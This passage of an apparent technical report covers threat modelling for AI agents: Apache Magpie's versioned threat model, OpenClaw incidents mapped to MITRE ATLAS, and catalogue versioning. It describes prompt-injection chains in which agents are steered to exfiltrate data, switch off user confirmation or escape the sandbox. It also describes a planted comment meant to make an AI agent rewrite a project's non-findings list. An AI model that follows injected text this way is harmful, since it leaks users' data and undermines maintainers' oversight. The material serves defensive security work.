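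| Attackers can't make a summary misleading | None, because the monitor doesn't check summaries | Adaptive tests, which cover only the attacks tried |

This layout makes it harder to use strong evidence for one claim as support for another. The proof in the first row, however rigorous, does not show whether the programmers left a route open. The last row has evidence but no argument that it applies to new attacks, so the developer should either claim less or add a control.

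Lee and colleagues explain why this method is harder to use for AI than for aircraft. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and often have no agreed right answer to test against. Many developers therefore argue that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces, even if nobody assessed the old one. The provider of a hosted model may also change it in ways the system owner doesn't control, so the case needs regular review.

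A careful assurance case can still assume an adversary that suits the defence, because the people who build a defence usually also write its threat model and can leave out whatever would defeat it. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that such omissions occur, at least by default. The original developers of the 12 defences had mostly tested them against fixed attacks, or against general search methods that took no account of the defence.

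One reply is that stating the adversary lets others see and challenge the choice. CaMeL explicitly assumed that the user's message could be trusted, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found their attack by asking where that assumption would fail. Stating the adversary helps only if readers look at the assumptions as well as the headline number.

Another approach is to take part of the choice away from the developer. Nasr and colleagues propose that every test use an attacker who knows the defence and has ample computing power. They also recommend that developers make their defences easy for others to attack, and that companies give human testers full details. Even then, they say, testing can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Independent testers can remove a developer's bias, but they can't try every attack.

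An adversary can also be unrealistically strong. Ma and colleagues argue that Nasr and colleagues' attacks test whether a defence can be broken in principle, whereas the attacker in Ma and colleagues' own study resembles someone who can post text online and rent a language model. Both results are useful, but developers shouldn't present resistance to the weaker attacker as resistance to the stronger one.

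The best way to check whether a threat model was chosen for convenience is to compare it with the deployment. Anyone can email Alice as often as they like, and rewording an attack takes little effort. AutoDojo's attacker needed only six rounds and no knowledge of the defence. For an assistant like Alice's, a threat model that covers only fixed attacks leaves out attackers who can already reach her inbox.

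## How a versioned threat model is written and used

A threat model is tested hardest when someone reports an attack and the maintainers have to decide whether it breaks a promise they made. AI tools have made such reports far more common. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) describe a dozen people reporting the same flaw at about the same time and supposedly amazing exploits that work only for someone who already controls the computer. They advise open-source projects to publish a threat model with explicit exclusions, so that maintainers can cite them when declining a report.

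A published model can be very short. Guidance from the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, gives the Apache Commons libraries as an example. Their model is just a warning that it is unsafe to give them possibly malicious input unless the project has specified otherwise. The guidance also suggests that anyone deploying software should write a wider model of their own system, using the models of its parts. For Alice's email assistant, those parts would include the agent framework, the mail server and any connected calendar.

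Apache Magpie's threat model, last revised on 5 November 2026, is much longer because its maintainers want to be able to use it to reach a verdict on any report. Magpie runs on a maintainer's computer and helps with jobs such as handling vulnerability reports and preparing releases. Its enforcement layer, a set of programs separate from its skills, runs outside the agent's sandbox and checks or limits what the agent does.

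### Which code the model describes

The header ties the threat model to one exact state of the code, commit 7d31a723d on the main branch (version 0.9.0.dev). Anyone can therefore check a statement in the model against the code its writers examined.

Many users will be running different code. The last release was 0.1.0, so people who installed it have an older version. People who install through a plugin marketplace get whatever is on the main branch that day, which may be newer. The header has no rule for judging reports about either version.

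Some other Apache projects do have a rule. Under Apache APISIX's *Threat Model* (2026), which covers a gateway that routes web traffic, maintainers judge a report about an older release by the model as it stood for that release. A security property they added later doesn't count against the older software. potiuk (2026) proposes the same approach in a draft for Jackrabbit Oak, a content repository, using the model at the release tag instead of the one on the development branch. This is fair to maintainers because it doesn't hold them to promises they hadn't yet made, but it doesn't help with releases that came out before the project had a model.

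Apache APISIX also identifies its code by a branch name and a date, without a commit, so two readers could check the threat model against different code from the same day.

### Who stands behind each statement

Every statement in Apache Magpie's model has a provenance tag, which records where it came from.

| Tag | Meaning | Can it close a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A file by the maintainers states it, and the tag cites that file | Yes |
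| Maintainer, with a month | A member of the project's management committee confirmed it on the record | Yes |
| Assumption, with a question number | It is a cautious default that nobody has confirmed | Not under the strict policy that the project chose |
| Inferred, with a question number | The drafter read it from the code or from the absence of a feature | No |

The tags keep the drafter's guesses separate from the project's decisions. The framework includes skills that prepare threat models, so the drafter may be an AI agent, which makes this separation more important. If an inferred disclaimer seems to cover a report, the report stays open until a maintainer confirms the disclaimer. A wrong guess can therefore waste the maintainers' time, but it can't hide a vulnerability.

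In the November version, 27 of the 36 claimed properties are documented, and maintainers confirmed the other nine. All 17 disclaimers are documented, and none of the claims is still an assumption or inference.

A documented statement can still be false, because the tag shows only that the project has committed itself in writing. For example, one documented rule forbids a project's custom settings from weakening the safety rules, but no code enforces it, so the language model that reads those settings has to apply it. The maintainer tag has a similar limit, because one committee member answered the 11 questions behind the November revision, although the project checked each answer against the code first.

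### Boundaries and personas

The threat model has nine trust boundaries. Five come from the first version, in May 2026, which covered only the skills for handling security reports. One of these is a boundary in time, because the details of a vulnerability are confidential until the public advisory appears. The other four apply to the whole framework and lie between the language model and the enforcement layer, between the software's source and the user's machine, between the configuration and the agent, and between the framework and other companies' models it uses for second opinions.

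Apache Magpie describes its attackers as eight personas, each with its own powers and limits. The May version had a malicious reporter, a contributor looking for hints of an undisclosed flaw, a compromised software dependency, a network attacker and a careless insider. The insider has no wish to do harm but may paste confidential text in the wrong place. The October revision added three more:

- The steered agent has read hostile content and does what it asks. It can produce any command and write to any file that the sandbox allows, but it can affect things outside the sandbox only through the enforcement layer or with the user's approval.
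- The hostile repository, which can plant its own configuration files, is one that the user opens but has not adopted. It can't change the user's own settings or installed plugins.
- The compromised source is a bad change to the framework's main branch that no second person reviewed, or a third-party collection of skills that an attacker has taken over.

The steered agent is a local form of the fully controlled model in Baig and colleagues' work. The enforcement layer treats an injected instruction and an honest mistake the same way, so whoever reports a failed check doesn't have to prove which one caused the failure.

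The compromised source is a less flattering persona for a project to include, because the project must admit that its own code could be the threat. The main branch currently requires automated checks but no approval from a second person. The maintainers kept this attacker in the model rather than assuming that someone reviews every change. Restoring mandatory review is one of three open questions.

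The threat model excludes a malicious user, a malicious model provider, and anyone who can already run code under the user's account outside the agent. It also excludes attackers who can break the encryption of connections to publicly trusted sites.

### Promises with conditions

Each of the 36 claimed properties comes with its conditions, a severity level and the symptom that would show a violation. The conditions often narrow the claim considerably.

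| Claimed property | Condition or limit | Violation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change a skill makes to outside systems waits for the user's confirmation | The user has not switched off the prompts | A change happens without a prompt | High |
| Tools send credentials only over verified encrypted connections, and don't forward them when redirected to another site | Eight named tools, except when connecting to the user's own machine | A credential goes out unencrypted or to another site | Critical |
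| Code that runs outside the sandbox comes only from places that the agent and the opened repository can't write to | Commands that the user approves to leave the sandbox don't count | Such code runs without approval | Critical |
| Every release contains only code that went through a pull request and passed the required checks | No promise of a second reviewer | The project releases code from outside a pull request | Critical |
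| The framework's tools send no usage data to anyone | The automated check only gives advice unless someone runs it in strict mode | A tool sends usage data | Medium |

The disclaimers list what users might wrongly expect. Many name a "false friend", a feature that looks like a protection but isn't one. For instance, the network gateway allows connections only to approved hosts, but an attacker can still send data out through an approved host such as GitHub. Under another disclaimer, the language model isn't guaranteed to follow a skill's instructions, so a line in a skill that forbids an action doesn't count as a control.

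Readers need the claims and disclaimers together, because the claims alone can make them expect far more protection than they get. For example, one claim is that a program called agent-guard inspects every shell command before it runs. But a disclaimer limits its checks to commands for git and GitHub, launches through one Python tool, and certain scripts that run outside the sandbox. Agent-guard has no check for commands that read the user's private keys, and it lets commands through if it crashes.

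### From report to verdict

A maintainer judges a report by going through nine checks in order and stopping at the first that applies. Every report must end in one of a fixed set of outcomes.

| Order | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It exactly matches a known non-finding | Closed as known |
| 2 | It concerns a component the project doesn't support | Closed as out of model |
| 3 | It needs a configuration the project doesn't support | Closed as out of model |
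| 4 | A dependency failed although the framework used it as documented | Closed as out of model |
| 5 | The attacker must control an input that the model trusts | Closed as out of model |
| 6 | The attacker needs an excluded power | Closed as out of model |
| 7 | A disclaimer covers it | Closed as by design |
| 8 | It violates a claimed property | Valid, or valid as hardening if it is a misuse that the project could easily prevent |
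| 9 | None of the above | Model gap |

A model gap is an attack that the threat model neither covers nor excludes. A report of one goes to the maintainers, who must decide how to handle it and revise the model. Without this category, they would have to assign an unfamiliar attack to one that doesn't fit, and they close the reports in most of the other categories.

The order has a large effect on the verdicts. Disclaimers come before claims, so a report that fits both is closed. A disclaimer that is too broad can therefore cancel a claim elsewhere in the document without anyone editing that claim.

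The same procedure would work for Alice's email assistant. Suppose its developers claim that no web request runs after the assistant has read an email, and state that they don't guarantee accurate summaries. They would accept a report that an email made the assistant fetch the attacker's page, but would close as "by design" a report that an email put a false phone number in a summary. If Alice connected a calendar, which the threat model doesn't cover, a report that a stranger's invitation leaked her account number would reveal a gap, and the developers would have to decide what they promise about calendars.

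### A redirected credential

Apache Magpie's worked example is an imagined report about the tool that connects the agent to GitLab, a code-hosting service. According to the report, the tool follows a redirect (a reply that directs a program to a different address) to another host and sends the user's access token there, where a network attacker gets it.

The report passes the first five checks. The list of known non-findings is empty, the GitLab tool is a supported component, and the attack needs no unusual configuration. The fault is in the tool, not in a dependency, and the redirect comes from the network, which the threat model lists as untrusted. Network attackers are among the personas, and no disclaimer covers the case. The eighth check applies because the project promises that this tool won't forward credentials to another site. The verdict is "valid", with critical severity.

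The sixth check is less clear than it appears in the example. The model assumes that a network attacker can't break into an encrypted connection, so this attacker couldn't insert a redirect into GitLab's reply. The redirect would have to come from GitLab's own server, perhaps through a page that forwards visitors to any address, or lead to an unencrypted address where the attacker could read the token. If a report didn't explain this, a strict reader could close it for assuming a power the model excludes, without considering the broken promise. Reporters therefore need to explain how the attacker causes each step.

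The verdict also depends on which tool has the fault. The promise names eight tools, but not the one for Forgejo, another code-hosting service, so the same fault in that tool would be a model gap. The maintainers want the promise to cover every tool eventually, but in November they limited it to the tools where they could support it.

### Testing the model on past reports

Before publishing the new version, the project tested the draft on about 40 items from its own history, including bug reports, code changes and automated code-scanning alerts. The project describes this backtest as blind. If applying the draft meant closing an item that the project had fixed, the draft was too permissive.

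Three parts of the draft failed:

- The draft listed tools for developing the framework as unsupported. This would have closed a report that a test program followed links to files outside the sandbox.
- It disclaimed all the agent's lists of forbidden actions as merely advisory. This would have closed a report that some rules against writing to files had no effect, although the agent software does enforce rules of that kind.
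- It disclaimed one program's limits on who may call it so broadly that the disclaimer also covered the program's policy file. This would have closed a report that the agent could edit the file.

The maintainers narrowed all three. A separate review then found two more faults. One disclaimer would have excused a failure to keep different projects' software containers apart, even though the project promises that separation. Under the rule about dependencies, a report of malicious dependency code escaping the framework's controls could have been closed. After the changes, none of the items the project had fixed would be closed.

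That result is weaker than it sounds because the project had revised the model to fit the test items. In November it added five claims to fill gaps the backtest had exposed, then reran the backtest on the same items. Passing the second time shows that the revisions did what the maintainers intended, but not that the model would handle new reports well. The test also detects only one kind of error. A model that closed nothing would pass, even though it would save the maintainers no work.

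A backtest on a project's own history can't reveal attacks that nobody has reported. The published results match past items to only 20 of the 36 claims. The other 16 include the promise never to run a reporter's code directly on the user's machine and four promises about what gets installed. Those protections may be sound, or it may be that nobody has tried to break them. For example, the disclaimer about containers undercut a promise that no past item matched, and it took a reviewer to notice the conflict.

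Apache Magpie now uses the backtest to block bad edits to the threat model. Widening a disclaimer, by mistake or on purpose, could close a whole class of real reports. The project therefore reruns the historical fixes whenever anyone proposes a change to the model, and rejects any change that would close one of them until someone narrows the change.

An outsider could also try to influence the text. Someone whose finding the project rejected might plant a comment saying the team had agreed to treat such findings as harmless, hoping an AI agent would copy this into the list of known non-findings. That list comes first in the order, so an entry there would override everything else. Each entry must cite an existing statement in the threat model that justifies it, and a third party's comment doesn't count.

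### Revisions and old references

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May | First version, for the security skills only, with five boundaries and five personas |
| 8 September | Adds the skills that write threat models, and attacks on them |
| 27 October | Extends the model to the whole framework, with 31 claimed properties, as an unconfirmed draft |
| 5 November | Maintainers answer 11 open questions, and the number of claimed properties rises to 36 |

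The model lists events, called revision triggers, that oblige the maintainers to revise it:

- The project ships a new family of skills, tool adapter, enforcement component or installation method.
- A component changes what it trusts or what runs outside the sandbox.
- Someone changes the security settings or the list of approved models.
- A report turns out to be a model gap.
- Someone closes a report on the strength of an unconfirmed statement.
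- A quarterly attack exercise or a pre-release audit takes place.

The trigger for a wrongly closed report is a useful backstop, because it applies only when someone has broken the rules against such closures. The quarterly exercise is less dependable, since the May text, which is still in the document, lists it as not yet scheduled. People also have to notice the other events, unless the project finds a way to detect them automatically.

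Two of the three open questions concern the missing second reviewer and the promises that name only some tools, both described above. The third concerns the outside models that give second opinions on code, some of which can read files outside the folder they receive. The project has neither promised to prevent this nor disclaimed responsibility for it, so any report about it goes to the maintainers.

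One appendix lists where each section of the May model now appears, and another keeps the full May text until the management committee approves its removal. Old references still work, but the old text can conflict with the new one. The May text describes the agent's lists of forbidden actions as advisory and lacks the exception for file rules, which the project added after the backtest showed it was needed. A maintainer who relied on the May text could repeat the mistake that the project had just corrected.

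### The Alpha-Omega rubric

The October restructuring followed a rubric from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security work. The rubric sets out 19 sections, from the header and scope, through inputs, adversaries and promises, to the list of outcomes. It also supplies shared terms for symptoms. Apache Magpie kept "crash", "information leak" and "wrong output", dropped the terms for memory errors, and added "unapproved action", "bypassed check" and "code execution" to suit an agent.

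A common structure helps when one team reviews many threat models. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how 75 project committees, with more than 180 repositories, prepared threat models before a large security scan. Alpha-Omega contributed a skill that helped draft them, and the foundation's security team checked that each model was correct and matched the code. In August 2026, the foundation scanned 230 repositories in three days using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

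Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less. The foundation attributes this to the AI spending less effort rediscovering design decisions that the projects had already documented. But scans would also cost less if a threat model wrongly excluded part of the code and the scan skipped it. Cost alone can't distinguish these cases, so the security team's review matters as much as the saving.

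### A threat model for scanners

Apache Groovy, a programming language that runs on the Java platform, has a machine-readable version of its threat model that scanning tools can use to classify their findings automatically. This file mirrors the written model, which remains authoritative. Apache Magpie has not yet produced a machine-readable version of its own model.

The file lists what an attacker can do, and any attack that requires something else is outside the model. The attacker can supply data to a program written in Groovy, and a local user can read whatever files the operating system permits. Groovy is meant to run code, so a vulnerability report that it ran the code someone gave it isn't valid. A report that a data file made the standard parser create an object of the attacker's choice would be valid and critical.

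The file also gives scanners rules for downgrading findings, each with an exception. Under one rule, an attack is out of scope if it depends on a program evaluating code that someone supplied, unless a Groovy component passed untrusted data to the evaluator without the programmer asking for it. Tools must send ambiguous findings to a person as model gaps and "never silently drop" them.

In Apache Groovy's process, reports classed as out of scope by default can still be promoted if the maintainers think the behaviour would surprise a developer who followed the documentation. This allows judgement that Apache Magpie's first-match rule doesn't, but it makes decisions less predictable.

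The file also shows how version and provenance labels can mislead. It applies to four release lines, from 3.0 to an early version of 6.0, but the limit on deeply nested JSON data begins only with 6.0.0, so a scanner has to read the notes to know which releases have it. In June 2026, the file marked its central rule as confirmed by the maintainers. The file defines that label to mean that the management committee has approved the document, but the document was still listed as a draft awaiting the committee's review.

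### OpenClaw's permanent draft

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* helps developers decide what to work on next. It lists 22 threats, grouped by the attacker's tactics, and rates 13 of them for likelihood and impact. It also describes five trust boundaries, three attack chains and the protections that the project still needs to build, such as a sandbox for installed skills. It doesn't list promises that a reported problem could violate, and a separate security policy defines which reports count.

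The ratings aren't fully consistent. Credential theft by a malicious skill and unauthorised command execution both have medium likelihood and critical impact, but the first is rated critical risk and the second high. OpenClaw's guide for contributors defines medium likelihood with critical impact as high risk, and reserves critical for full system compromise or high likelihood. Command execution would fit the exception for full system compromise better than credential theft would.

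OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026) has a less informative version label than Apache Magpie's. In May 2026, the document was labelled 1.0-draft and gave 4 February as its last update. The current text is still labelled 1.0-draft but gives no date or software release, so a reader can't tell how many releases have come out since anyone checked a given statement.

The threat model's text has changed, but its label is still version 1.0-draft. It used to describe the marketplace's keyword filter, and now describes a scanner that examines the code itself, a review by a language model and an optional virus scan. It also marks an earlier recommendation, to verify senders' identities, as largely done. A researcher who cites version 1.0-draft could mean either text, and one who tested the old filter might seem to be wrong about the new checks.

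OpenClaw's maintainers kept every old link working when they split the page into several. They also aim to look at proposed threats within 48 hours. They then check that the attack is feasible, give it a number and a risk level, and add it to the model. This process makes it easy to add threats, but it doesn't show readers which version of the software each threat applies to.

### "Outside the threat model"

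OpenClaw's security policy excludes reports of "prompt-injection-only chains without a boundary bypass". But the project's threat model gives direct prompt injection its highest priority and describes a chain in which a hostile web page makes the agent send data to an attacker. The project could therefore consider this chain a serious threat but reject a vulnerability report that demonstrates it.

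There are good reasons for such an exclusion. If, as David C argues, nobody can completely stop a language model from following hostile text, another example of it doing so doesn't identify a bug that a programmer can fix. People could also report endless variations of the same injection, leaving maintainers less time for reports of a broken login or an escape from the sandbox. The project still plans defenses against injection, including checks on sensitive actions and a list of approved web addresses.

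Researchers can reply that users lose their data whether or not the attack broke a boundary. It is also unclear what counts as breaking one. OpenClaw lists external content as a trust boundary, which it protects by wrapping outside text in random tags and adding a security notice. If the agent follows instructions on a web page anyway, a researcher can argue that the attack broke this boundary. A maintainer can answer that the tags were in place and that the agent used only permitted tools.

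A researcher has a stronger case for having a report accepted when ordinary code could have stopped the harm. After a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI released a fix, even though the attack began with a prompt injection. The OpenClaw attack that MITRE investigated also began with a prompt injection and ended with the attacker sending the agent commands from a remote server. Developers can reasonably decline a report that only rewords a known injection, but declining a whole attack chain because it began with one could cause them to miss a later step they can fix.

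Insecure default settings raise a similar question. The sample configuration for Apache APISIX contains a publicly known administrator key, with a warning to change it before real use. The maintainers close any report that relies on the unchanged key, both because they have told operators to replace it and because the default settings accept administrative requests only from the same machine. A critic could reply that some operators will miss the warning, and that the software could generate a random key instead. The project's threat model makes operators responsible for changing the key, but it doesn't establish whether the default is a good one.

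Exclusions can also leave an attack that no project takes responsibility for. Apache Groovy excludes hostile text that reaches an AI agent through build or test output, because the project expects the agent to treat that output as data. Suppose an OpenClaw agent runs a Groovy build, follows an instruction in the output and uses a permitted tool to send private files to an attacker. Groovy's maintainers could call this the agent's responsibility, and OpenClaw's could call it a prompt injection that bypassed no boundary. Whoever deploys the two together would have to include the attack in their own threat model and restrict what the agent can send after it reads build output.

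## Shared threat catalogues and their versions

Anyone who deploys Groovy and OpenClaw together has two threat models to combine, which may describe the same attack in different words. Shared threat catalogues, which are public, numbered lists of attack techniques, give attacks common names. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue for AI systems, groups its techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. Each technique has an identifier, and case studies show how attackers or researchers have combined techniques. The software consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise.

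But a catalogue can't replace an adversary model. A proof needs an attacker with fixed limits, like Dolev and Yao's, whereas MITRE keeps adding techniques to ATLAS as people report them. ATLAS listed 66 techniques in its September 2025 release and 84 by November, so a developer who had dealt with the whole September list would have had more to address two months later. ATLAS also can't specify which components Alice's email assistant trusts or what counts as a breach of her privacy. Its entry for prompt injection is the same whether or not an assistant has a runtime monitor.

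*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, instead sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. These categories are close to the headings of an adversary model, but developers still have to decide which goals and capabilities their own attacker has.

### ATLAS from 5.0.0 to 2026.05

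Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), they include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, discovering its tools, stealing credentials from its settings and sending data out through a tool call. The catalogue has grown quickly since then.

| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
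|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

The first two rows come from MITRE's changelogs, with the earlier row taken from MITRE (2021). The third comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor page that credits MITRE's changelog. For the last row, the data file from MITRE (2026) gives the tactics and techniques, and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives the other figures.

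Many published counts are hard to compare. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (August 2026) gives ATLAS 170 techniques but doesn't name a release. CyberDefenders reaches about 170 only by including sub-techniques. Comparing 170 with the 66 techniques in version 5.0.0 would suggest that the catalogue had more than doubled, when it had grown by about half. The number of tactics can also mislead. It was 16 in both 2021 and 2026 but fell to 15 in between, so the two sets of 16 may differ.

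The growth is also a poor measure of how fast attackers invent new methods, because some of it reflects how much work people put into the catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which MITRE worked with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, so a threat model that cites 2026.05 may already be several releases behind.

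Version 5.0.0 introduced a maturity field, which records the strongest evidence that a technique works:

- Feasible: it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A technique's maturity rating helps a team decide what to look at first, but it doesn't describe the team's own system. An attack rated only as feasible could be easy against Alice's assistant. The rating can also go out of date. In February 2026, MITRE rated the poisoning of an agent's memory as demonstrated. *MITRE ATLAS*, an anonymous reference page, reports that Microsoft confirmed real attacks of this kind the same month, which would make the technique realized.

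### How OpenClaw incidents became entries

MITRE published its investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February 2026, six days after the last of the four incidents it covers. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team mapped each incident to ATLAS techniques, drew the attack paths as a graph and looked for the techniques that attackers rely on most.

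In one incident, a researcher found that clicking a link to a malicious page could give an attacker control of the user's computer within milliseconds. MITRE's table has a technique for each main step:

1. The user opens the link (User Execution: Malicious Link).
2. The attacker reaches OpenClaw's local gateway and changes the agent's settings, for example to switch off user confirmation (Modify AI Agent Configuration).
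3. Commands run outside the sandbox, directly on the user's machine (Escape to Host).

The second technique had been in ATLAS since version 5.0.0. Vectra AI lists the third among the additions in version 5.4.0, released in February. ATLAS records the whole attack as case study AML.CS0050. The flaw it exploited in certain versions of OpenClaw has the CVE number CVE-2026-25253. A software update can fix that flaw, but the three techniques remain relevant to other agents.

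Another case study, AML.CS0049, describes a poisoned skill that researchers published on ClawdHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills. They exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it had more than 4,000 recorded downloads within an hour. ATLAS now has a technique for this kind of attack, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0104). MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* reproduces the ATLAS definition, which covers any agent tool and gives OpenClaw's hub as one example of where attackers might publish.

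MITRE says the investigation discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but also that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. These statements can't both be true of the same seven techniques. A technique that works on only one product is of little use in a general catalogue, so the second statement is the better reason to include the seven.

The investigation is weak evidence about which techniques attackers use most. It covers four cases involving one product, and the report describes security researchers' work in all four. MITRE suggests treating maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, but a technique can be demonstrated often because researchers find it interesting. The report is more useful for finding gaps in defences. For example, changing an agent's configuration was among the most common techniques, yet MITRE listed its mitigations as "still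 under investigation".

### OWASP's lists and the MAESTRO playbook

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes several lists that apply to agents. Its agentic threat taxonomy of February 2025 numbers threats from T1 to T15, and a later top ten for agents runs from ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP also has a top ten for applications built on language models. The lists don't match ATLAS exactly. The anonymous page pairs OWASP's ASI06, memory poisoning, with ATLAS technique AML.T0080, but shows no ATLAS coverage of ASI08, cascading failures.

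MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers and looks for threats within and across them. An open-source playbook based on MAESTRO and OWASP's work takes developers through ten phases of threat modelling. The playbook uses OWASP's T1 to T15 and adds 32 threats, numbered T16 to T47. Its *Changelog* (2026) warns that the added numbers "may diverge from future official OWASP ASI taxonomy releases". If OWASP adds its own T16, a threat model that cites only "T16" could refer to either threat. Writing "MAESTRO playbook 1.0.0, T16" avoids this ambiguity.

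The playbook also has a table of the documents it depends on, with the version, date and status of each. This is good practice, but the table needs checking. In February 2026, it listed the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol as "current", although two later revisions were out. The playbook's instructions for AI-assisted threat modelling go further and have the agent record the exact commit of the playbook and the files it read, so a later reviewer can tell which version of the threat list the agent used.

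### Same number, different meaning

MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on computer systems in general. Version 19, released in April 2026, split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The security company SCYTHE explains that some techniques hide an attack, while others break the defender's ability to detect anything. Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112.

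A change in what an entry covers is harder to notice than a deletion because the link still works. Suppose a threat model from 2025 lists TA0005 as addressed by its controls, when the entry covered both an agent that hides its actions and one that disables its monitor. Anyone who looks up TA0005 today will find only the first.

Entries can also move or get new names. In the same release, Email Spoofing became a sub-technique of a new technique, Social Engineering (T1684), according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). ATLAS version 5.0.0 renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. Vectra AI's guide covers releases up to February 2026 but still lists the technique under its old name.

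Changes in one catalogue can break links to another. ATLAS took many of its tactics from ATT&CK, and its May 2026 data still includes Defense Evasion, which ATT&CK had split into two tactics a month earlier. An ATLAS technique listed under Defense Evasion might now belong under either of them. The catalogues also increasingly overlap. In October 2026, ATT&CK version 20 added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). Each reference in a threat model should therefore give the catalogue, its version, and the entry's identifier and name.

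### Following changes with ATT&CK's changelogs

ATT&CK makes this kind of upkeep fairly easy. MITRE's *Version History* keeps past versions of the site online, so a reader can see what an old reference pointed to at the time. Individual entries have version numbers too. The October release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2026), link to a human-readable changelog and machine-readable JSON files, each covering the differences between two releases. The notes sort changes into categories, and anyone maintaining a threat model needs to respond differently to each.

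| Change in ATT&CK | What it means | What to do in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| New | The entry exists only in the new release | Decide whether it applies, and record the reason if it doesn't |
| Major version change | For example, from 1.0 to 2.0 | Reread the entry and every statement that cites it |
| Minor version change | For example, from 1.0 to 1.1 | Check whether the change affects the statements that cite it |
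| Patch | A correction, such as a typo or link, with no new version number | Usually nothing |
| Revocation | Another entry replaces this one | Cite the replacement and keep the old identifier in a note |
| Deprecation | The entry is no longer in use and has no replacement | Describe the threat in the model's own words if it still applies |
| Deletion | The entry is no longer in the data | Cite the last release that contained it |

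A program can compare the changed entries with those a threat model cites and open a review for each match. It won't find a match for a new technique, because the threat model can't yet cite it, so a person has to read the list of additions. A team that has skipped releases has to work through more than one file. Going from version 19.2 to 20.1, for example, takes the file for 19.2 to 20.0 and the file for 20.0 to 20.1.

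Old references are worth keeping even after MITRE withdraws an entry. Version 20 restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11. A team that had kept its old note could reuse the analysis after checking that it still applied.

### Mapping the email assistant

Suppose the developers of Alice's assistant mapped the attack on her account number in mid-2025, using LLM Plugin Compromise for the step where the model makes the web request. When they move the mapping to ATLAS 5.0.0, they update that name and adopt the new technique for sending data out through a tool.

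| Step in the attack | Technique in ATLAS 5.0.0 | Change from the old mapping | What the threat model still has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows an instruction in a stranger's email | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | None | Who can email Alice, how often, and what they know about the assistant |
| The model calls the web tool | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Renamed from LLM Plugin Compromise | Which calls the runtime monitor denies |
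| The request carries the account number to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Added | Whether revealing part of the number counts as a breach |

Another new entry, Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools, is harder to decide on. It would apply to an injection that made the assistant look up the account number. In Alice's case, the assistant had looked up the number before it read the email, so the developers could reasonably leave this technique out. They should record why, because it would become relevant if the order of those steps changed. The entry for memory poisoning applies only if the assistant can save what it reads.

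The developers should review the mapping when they move to 2026.05, even if the assistant hasn't changed. In early 2026, ATLAS added AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099). Zenity, a security company that contributes to ATLAS, describes this as placing malicious content on a victim's system where an agent may later use it. An email waiting in Alice's inbox arguably fits that description as well as it fits indirect prompt injection. One team might list both techniques and another only one, so the number of techniques in a mapping is a poor measure of how many different attacks a system faces.

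Marking a technique as covered also doesn't show that the defence is any good. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a MITRE study of 144 rules for detecting attacks on Windows, which found that links to ATT&CK techniques alone don't reveal the depth or quality of the coverage. In the same way, the developers might mark the exfiltration technique as covered because the runtime blocks any outgoing email that contains Alice's account number, even though an attacker could still learn the number by seeing which guess is blocked.

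## How changes to a system invalidate its threat model

The developers of Alice's assistant may have to review their threat model because MITRE has added a technique, but changes to the assistant itself will cause most of their reviews. A security claim covers only one version of a system, and the work that a change causes depends on the evidence behind the claim:

- Re-proving means showing that a theorem's conditions hold for the new version. If they don't, the developers have to find another argument or withdraw the claim.
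- Re-measuring means running the tests again, because the old rates describe a system that people no longer use.
- Re-reading means checking that a statement is still true, such as who can write to a calendar.

Re-proving is often less work than it sounds. The fence theorem covers every plan, so the developers of a new version only have to check that it meets the theorem's conditions and don't have to redo the Isabelle proof.

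### What each kind of change affects

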